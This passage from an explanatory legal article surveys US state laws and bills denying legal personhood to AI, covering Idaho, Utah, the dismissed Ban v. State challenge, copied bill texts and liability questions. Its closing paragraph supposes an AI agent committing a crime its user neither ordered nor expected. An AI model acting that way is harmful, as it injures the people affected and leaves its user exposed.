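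A simpler theory is that "person" just means "human being", as Brooks said. Liebman objects that this lists who the persons are without explaining why. Kalantry adds that it can't account for corporations, which both states still treat as persons. The Utah Attorney General's Office more accurately said that personhood belongs to humans and to entities that the legislature and common law have explicitly recognised. A legislature can enact that description, but it is more of a list than a theory, so it will give judges little help in hard cases.

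### *Ban v. State*

The only known court challenge to either law is *Ban v. State*, which the Nonhuman Rights Project and Joel Ban, a Salt Lake City lawyer, filed in a Utah trial court on 29 January 2025. They asked the court to declare the whole Utah law invalid under the state constitution. AI was a side issue in the case. The Nonhuman Rights Project mentioned that artificial general intelligence was "potentially only decades away, if that" as one reason the law on personhood might need to change.

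The plaintiffs made four claims. Two were that the legislature had taken over the work of judges by dictating the result whenever someone asked a court to recognise a nonhuman person. The third was that it had bound future legislatures, contrary to a clause against irrevocable grants of privileges. The fourth was that the law had deprived pets with trusts of their right to a remedy in court.

The state had a good answer to the claims about judges. The Utah Supreme Court said in 2019 that the legislature may reverse the courts' common-law decisions, so the legislature can presumably also settle a common-law question in advance. A Utah judge therefore cannot use the common law to make an AI system a person while the ban stands. The state's argument does not extend to constitutional rights. If a court held that the state or federal constitution protected an AI system, a Utah statute could not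 take that protection away.

The trial court did not decide any of this. The plaintiffs had not claimed that the law injured them personally, and relied on a Utah rule that let suitable parties raise questions of great public importance. The state replied that someone with a pet trust would be a better plaintiff, and that animal rights were a political question unfit for judges to decide. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)* (2025) answered that the group had only to be *an* appropriate plaintiff, not the best one, and that the court could judge the law's validity without deciding whether any animal should have rights.

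While the case was under way, the legislature passed a law abolishing this kind of public-interest standing, effective 7 May 2025. The plaintiffs argued that it did not apply to a suit they had already filed. Liebman reports that the court dismissed the case on 8 May as non-justiciable, meaning that it was not a dispute the court could decide. The constitutional questions therefore remain open, and someone with a direct stake, such as the trustee of a pet trust, could raise them again.

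In June 2026, Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review described the case as pending. This appears to be a mistake, because the case had been dismissed and there is no public sign that the plaintiffs appealed. The article mentions neither the dismissal nor an appeal.

### Repeal and review

Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem, objects mainly that laws of this kind close the question of AI personhood "permanently". They have no sunset clause and no procedure for taking account of new science. Rost proposes a ten-year sunset, after which a law would lapse unless legislators renewed it. At the least, Rost would require a legislature to review its ban if a body such as the National Academies found that the science of AI minds had materially changed.

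The laws do not forbid AI personhood permanently, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. In a concurring opinion in *Thomas v. Daughters of Utah Pioneers* (1948), Chief Justice Roger McDonough of the Utah Supreme Court reasoned that if a legislature could pass "irrepealable laws", each one could remove subjects from its successors' control until they had no power left. The Nonhuman Rights Project quoted this opinion against Utah's ban, but it helps the state more, because if no legislature can bind its successors, the ban does not bind them either. The Utah Attorney General's Office made the same point to the court, saying that nothing in the law prevents future legislatures from "readily amending or repealing" it.

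Utah's ban therefore does little to constrain the legislature, even though it lists the legislature among the bodies that must obey it. Lawmakers who wanted to make an AI system a person could change the ban in the same bill, a power that courts, cities and agencies lack. The same is presumably true in Idaho, because McDonough's reasoning is not specific to Utah and the text of Idaho's law contains no obstacle to repeal.

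Rost's stronger argument is that nothing forces legislators to revisit the question. Repeal requires someone to introduce a bill and win a majority, and both bans passed by wide margins. If the bans had a sunset clause, supporters would have to win a new vote to keep them.

Rost also worries that officials will treat the science as settled. Rost cites a 1996 act of Congress that barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its funds to promote gun control. The act did not ban research on gun violence, but by Rost's account funding for that research fell by 96 percent. The comparison is weak because, as Rost admits, the AI laws do not restrict research funding.

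The case for scientific review is stronger for other states' bills than for these two laws. Some of those bills declare that AI is not conscious, which new evidence could contradict. Idaho's and Utah's laws do not mention consciousness. They also deny personhood to animals, yet both states have laws against torturing animals, which would make little sense if animals could not suffer. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median answer put the odds of AI having any inner experience within ten years at 25 to 30 percent. If AI did develop inner experience, an AI system in Idaho or Utah would be in roughly the position of a dog, able to suffer but not a legal person. Legislators would then have a strong reason to ban mistreating AI systems, and they could do so without repealing either law.

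## Did later bills follow Idaho and Utah?

Legislators in several states have borrowed wording from the two laws, but no other state has enacted either ban. North Dakota legislators started with Idaho's text but replaced it with a definition. Bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington copied Utah's text, and there is no record of a floor vote on any of them. Since 2025, a separate group of bills has dealt only with AI, mostly to stop companies from blaming their software for harm. Tennessee enacted one of them.

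| State and bill | Model | Sponsor's stated reason | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota HB 1361 (2023) | Idaho at first, then a definition | To keep personhood for human beings | Law since April 2023 |
| Missouri HB 721 (2025) and HB 2286 (2026) | Utah | None on record | No sign of passage |
| South Carolina H. 3796 (2025) | Utah | None on record | No sign of passage |
| Washington HB 2029 (2025) | Utah, shortened | To resist an "anti-development agenda" | No sign of passage |
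| Missouri nonsentience bills (2025 and 2026) | Their own | To keep liability with people and companies | No sign of passage |
| Ohio HB 469 | Shares wording with Missouri's nonsentience bills | Human beings bear God's image | Still pending in June 2026 |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 (2026) | AI only | To stop companies blaming AI | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| Tennessee SB 837 (2026) | AI only, a definition | AI executives, candidates and companions | Law since April 2026 |
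| Kentucky proposal (2026) | AI only | To stop criminals hiding behind AI | Announced in September 2026 |

### North Dakota's definition

Cole Christensen, a North Dakota state representative, brought House Bill 1361 to a committee in January 2023, about six months after Idaho's law took effect. The first draft, the Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, has the same section title as Idaho's law and the same four categories in the same order. Its saving clause is also nearly identical, and includes an awkward phrase about the status of a legal person "in or of any municipality" that two drafters are unlikely to have written independently.

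The draft also repeated a mistake that Idaho had corrected. Like the Idaho Legislature's discarded *House Bill No. 647* (2022), it denied personhood to "animals" rather than to "nonhuman animals".

Christensen's North Dakota draft went further than Idaho's law in two ways. It added corporations and governmental entities to the list, and it denied everything on the list "any right personhood entails" as well as personhood itself. Because its saving clause was worded as loosely as Idaho's, the draft, read literally, would have stopped new companies from owning property or signing contracts. Utah's law leaves open whether granting a single right breaches the ban, but under the North Dakota draft it would have.

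In written testimony in the North Dakota House Human Services Committee's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), Christensen said he came to the subject after reading a World Economic Forum article about legal personhood for nature, and then another suggesting that a legislature could make AI a legal person so that it could count as an inventor under patent law. He wrote that he did not believe human rights were "equal or inferior to spiders, rocks, or artificial intelligence". A campaign page for the bill, NDCAN's *House Bill 1361*, repeated Nichols's argument about access to natural resources.

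AI got more attention in North Dakota than in Idaho or Utah. One resident wrote to the committee that machines were replacing truck drivers and warehouse workers and might one day want human rights. Jacob Thomsen, of the North Dakota Family Alliance's lobbying arm, mentioned a man who had married his computer. Thomsen also told legislators that a federal judge had overturned the Klamath River's personhood in 2020, but he appears to have confused the river with Lake Erie.

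Richard Jensen, an electrical engineer from Bismarck, made the most practical argument. He feared that if the law treated an AI system as a person, victims would have to sue something with no bank account, and its builder would face no consequences. Liability became the main reason for bills of this kind two years later.

Christensen offered to take corporations and governmental entities off the list. On 8 March 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee instead replaced his text with an amendment to the state's general definition of "person". In the current code, published by the North Dakota Legislative Assembly, the word covers individuals, organisations and government bodies, and "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". The House passed this version by 85 votes to 5 and the Senate by 47 to 0, according to the Assembly's enacted text,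 *House Bill No. 1361* (2023). The North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023) gives its effective date as 12 April.

Sources disagree about whether North Dakota's law is a ban on AI personhood. Tony Rost's article in The Regulatory Review and SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* both group North Dakota with Idaho and Utah. Liebman does not count it among the nonpersonhood statutes, because the enacted law sets out how to read the word "person" in the state code and does not prohibit anyone from granting personhood.

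Liebman is right. If a North Dakota statute allows "a person" to own land, an AI system cannot use that statute to own land, so in most disputes the result would be the same as in Idaho. But the definition would not stop a judge from recognising a right under the common law, or a city council from protecting AI systems without calling them persons. North Dakota's bill began as a copy of Idaho's ban but became law as a definition.

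### The copies of Utah's law

Rost wrote that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri use Utah's list of 11 prohibited categories and its definitions. The bill texts mostly support this, although only one of the three is a nearly exact copy.

The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 3796* (2025) has all eight of Utah's definitions and all 11 of the categories Utah excludes from legal personhood, in the same order, with small changes for the names of South Carolina's institutions and the numbering of its laws. It also has the stray semicolon that ends Utah's definition of "human being", where Utah's other definitions end with a full stop.

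The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 2286* also has the eight definitions and 11 categories. Utah's last category covers any other member of a "taxonomic domain" (the broadest rank in the classification of living things) that is not a human being. Missouri's refers to a "taxonomic species" instead, but the difference matters little.

Washington's *House Bill 2029* (2025) changes more of the wording. It keeps the 11 categories in order but only five of the definitions, and it replaces "human being" with "natural person". Rost's claim that the three bills have the "same statutory definitions" is therefore too strong for Washington, but the list, which runs from AI through atmospheric gases to astronomical objects and weather, is too unusual to have been written independently.

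Rost adds that coordinated campaigns often circulate model legislation. Utah's text may have spread this way, but Rost names no group that circulated it. The semicolon is evidence that drafters copied the text, but not that they coordinated, since a legislator's staff can copy a statute from Utah's website.

Washington is the only one of the three states where a sponsor's reason is on record, and that reason closely resembles Utah's. In November 2024, voters in Everett approved a ballot initiative giving the Snohomish River legal rights. Hunter Abell, a Republican state representative, responded three months later with House Bill 2029, which he presented as an answer to "a radical, anti-development agenda". As in Utah, a campaign for a particular body of water prompted the bill, and AI was included as part of a longer list.

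Utah's text was an odd choice for this purpose. Everett's voters had given the river rights, while the bill prohibited "legal personhood" and defined it in nearly the same ambiguous way as Utah's law. Anyone using the bill against the river would first have had to persuade a court that the river's rights amounted to personhood. Florida's law, which bars local governments from granting any rights to nature, would have been a better model.

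None of these bills got far. The Washington House of Representatives' *Introduction of Bills* (2025) records that Abell's bill went to the Civil Rights and Judiciary Committee on 27 February 2025, and FastDemocracy's *HB 2029* lists no later action. South Carolina's bill went to a committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and the state's bill history lists nothing after that.

Missouri legislators have tried twice to pass a law against AI personhood. The House did not send the first bill to a committee until 15 May 2025, over four months after it was filed, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 721*. Mazzie Christensen sponsored the second bill, which the official summary describes as similar to the first (Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 2286*). The last step listed in LegiList's *HB 2286* is a second reading on 8 January 2026.

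### Bills about AI alone

The most detailed of the AI-only bills is also from Missouri. *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* would create an "AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act". It declares AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under state law" and denies them personhood. An AI system could not marry a human or another AI, own property, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. Anything it produced or managed would belong to the people or organisations responsible for the system.

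Under the bill, whoever deployed or used the system would bear the main responsibility for harm it caused, and a developer could be liable for design defects. Any attempt to blame only the AI would be void, and a company could not escape liability by calling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

Very little of this comes from Idaho or Utah. The bill does not mention rivers or animals, and it takes its definition of AI from federal law, whereas the two earlier statutes do not define AI. Unlike them, it also addresses companies run entirely by software, by requiring human managers. The drafting is not always careful, though. The bill defines "emergent properties" as unprogrammed behaviour that appears to mimic human sentience, but never uses the term.

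The bill would also exempt developers and deployers from punitive damages and criminal liability, even in cases of gross negligence, if they followed the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Victims could still recover ordinary compensation, but the exemption counts against the bill as a way to hold AI companies to account.

Ohio's House Bill 469 has similar rules against AI spouses, managers and owners. The two bills also deny, in the same words, that AI can have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". So bills in this group also copied text, but from each other or a common source rather than from Idaho or Utah. Missouri's first nonsentience bill dates from February 2025, according to BillTrack50, and died that May.

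The sponsor of the Ohio bill was asked how he could be confident that AI would never have inner experience. According to The Regulatory Review, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that human beings are made in God's image. That answer is much closer to the arguments about human uniqueness in Utah and North Dakota than to any argument about liability.

The liability rules don't need the accompanying declarations that AI is not conscious. Dogs are sentient, and the law still holds owners responsible when their dogs bite. A legislature could make companies pay for the harm their AI systems cause and leave the question of consciousness to scientists.

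Missouri's legislators had other concerns as well. KCUR (2026) reported that Mike Moon, a Republican who sponsored a similar bill in the state Senate, had tried an AI companion called Pi. "It never told me that I was wrong," he told a committee in March 2026. LegiPlex describes a Senate version, SB 859, that would also let courts hold a parent company responsible for harm done by a subsidiary's AI.

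A Missouri House committee approved its bill 10 to 0, according to the House's *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. None of the nonsentience bills is known to have gone further. BillTrack50 shows that one of the 2026 versions went to a committee in February, but it lists no vote by a full chamber.

### Oklahoma and Tennessee

Cody Maynard, a Republican, wrote Oklahoma's House Bill 3546. He told the Oklahoma Voice that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions. But SAN reported that his main reason was to make sure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI".

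The Oklahoma House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026 (LexBlog, 2026). A Senate committee approved it in April, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), but it went no further. Maynard said in HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* that his AI bills "got caught up in the Senate" along with many others, and that he would look for ways to revive some of the ideas.

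Tennessee's bill was originally much broader than the law it became. Mark Pody introduced Senate Bill 837 in February 2025, and Michele Reneau sponsored the House version. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the bill first defined "life" as the condition that separates animals from inorganic matter, and a "natural person" as a living member of *Homo sapiens*. On 6 April 2026 the Senate cut these definitions and kept only the rule that "person" in the Tennessee code does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or "any type of machine".

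According to FastDemocracy, the Senate passed the shorter bill the same day, the House passed it two days later, and it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it. Like North Dakota, Tennessee changed a definition but did not forbid anyone from granting personhood.

The sponsors gave three reasons for the bill in the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, candidates in Wyoming and abroad had tried to run AI systems for public office, and people had died in incidents linked to AI companions. The new definition helps with executives and candidates wherever Tennessee law requires them to be persons, but it doesn't address the deaths because it puts no duty on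 the companies that make AI companions.

The votes in Oklahoma and Tennessee support Liebman's suspicion that AI personhood divides the parties less than personhood for animals and rivers does. Both states' Houses passed their bills with more votes than they have Republican members, so many Democrats must have voted yes. In the Utah House, only one Democrat voted for the ban. The Tennessee Senate vote is less clear, because it was 26 to 6 and Democrats hold six seats there.

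### Could a company blame its AI?

Lawyers who spoke to SAN agreed that AI personhood could weaken liability. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, said that if somebody were "silly enough to want to confer legal personhood on a program", the people who built it might argue that they were not responsible for what it did. Kalantry said that if a self-driving car were a legal person, for example, someone it injured might be unable to hold the manufacturer liable.

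In Katherine Forrest's account, legal personhood for AI would not completely protect a system's owners from liability. A legal person can own another legal person, as a parent company owns a subsidiary, and courts sometimes make the parent pay for what the subsidiary does. Whether they do depends partly on whether the two kept their affairs properly separate.

No state treats AI as a person, so no company can yet defend itself by saying that its software is the one to sue. Froomkin thought a more urgent problem for legislators was that in some states it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service. The liability rules for the two are very different, and someone harmed by a chatbot may need a lot of expensive legal work to find out which apply.

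A company can also avoid paying damages without claiming that its AI is a person. In a negligence case, it may succeed by arguing that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what the system would do. Tennessee's definition and the Idaho and Utah bans would not affect that defence, but Missouri's nonsentience bill might, because it assigns responsibility for the harm. Such rules matter much more than a ban on personhood if the aim is to stop companies from escaping liability.

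### Pressure from the White House

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discouraged states from regulating AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold broadband grants from states that passed them. The order did not mention personhood. By June 2026 the White House had not indicated that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order, HPPR reported.

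The threat still affected a bill in Missouri. Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator, had proposed to deny AI legal personhood, make owners and operators responsible for the harm their systems cause, and ban harmful deepfakes. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that two fellow Republicans stalled the bill during floor debate because they feared Missouri would lose almost $90 million for rural internet access.

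Nicola then called Alex Meyer, the White House's director of intergovernmental affairs, to argue for the bill. Meyer told him it was too broad, some of the penalties were "a bit steep" and it would restrict developers too much. By April Nicola was working on an eleventh version. He was willing to soften it for developers, but said the threat to federal funds "makes me want to push back even harder".

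None of Meyer's reported objections was about personhood. Events in Tennessee also suggest that the White House was not concerned about personhood bills. The White House called a senator there about a different bill, on child safety and transparency, and he cut parts of it at the White House's suggestion. Pody's definition of "person" passed the same week, and Mitchell reports no objection to it. Simply stating that AI is not a person places no burden on AI companies. Maynard did not think his Oklahoma bills conflicted with the order either, since none of them regulated how businesses use AI.

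### Kentucky

Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, Kentucky, announced the most recent proposal in September 2026. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported that the bill would confirm that AI cannot be a person or be used to avoid criminal liability. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, wrote that it targets people who use AI to carry out a crime and then try to avoid responsibility for it.

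Criminal law already covers the simplest cases. Someone who deliberately uses an AI system to commit fraud is as guilty as someone who uses a telephone to do it. The harder case is an AI agent that commits a crime its user neither ordered nor expected. Many crimes require intent, and the user may have had none. Declaring that the agent is not a person would not change that, so Kentucky's legislators would have to decide separately how careless a user must be before the state can punish her for what her software did.
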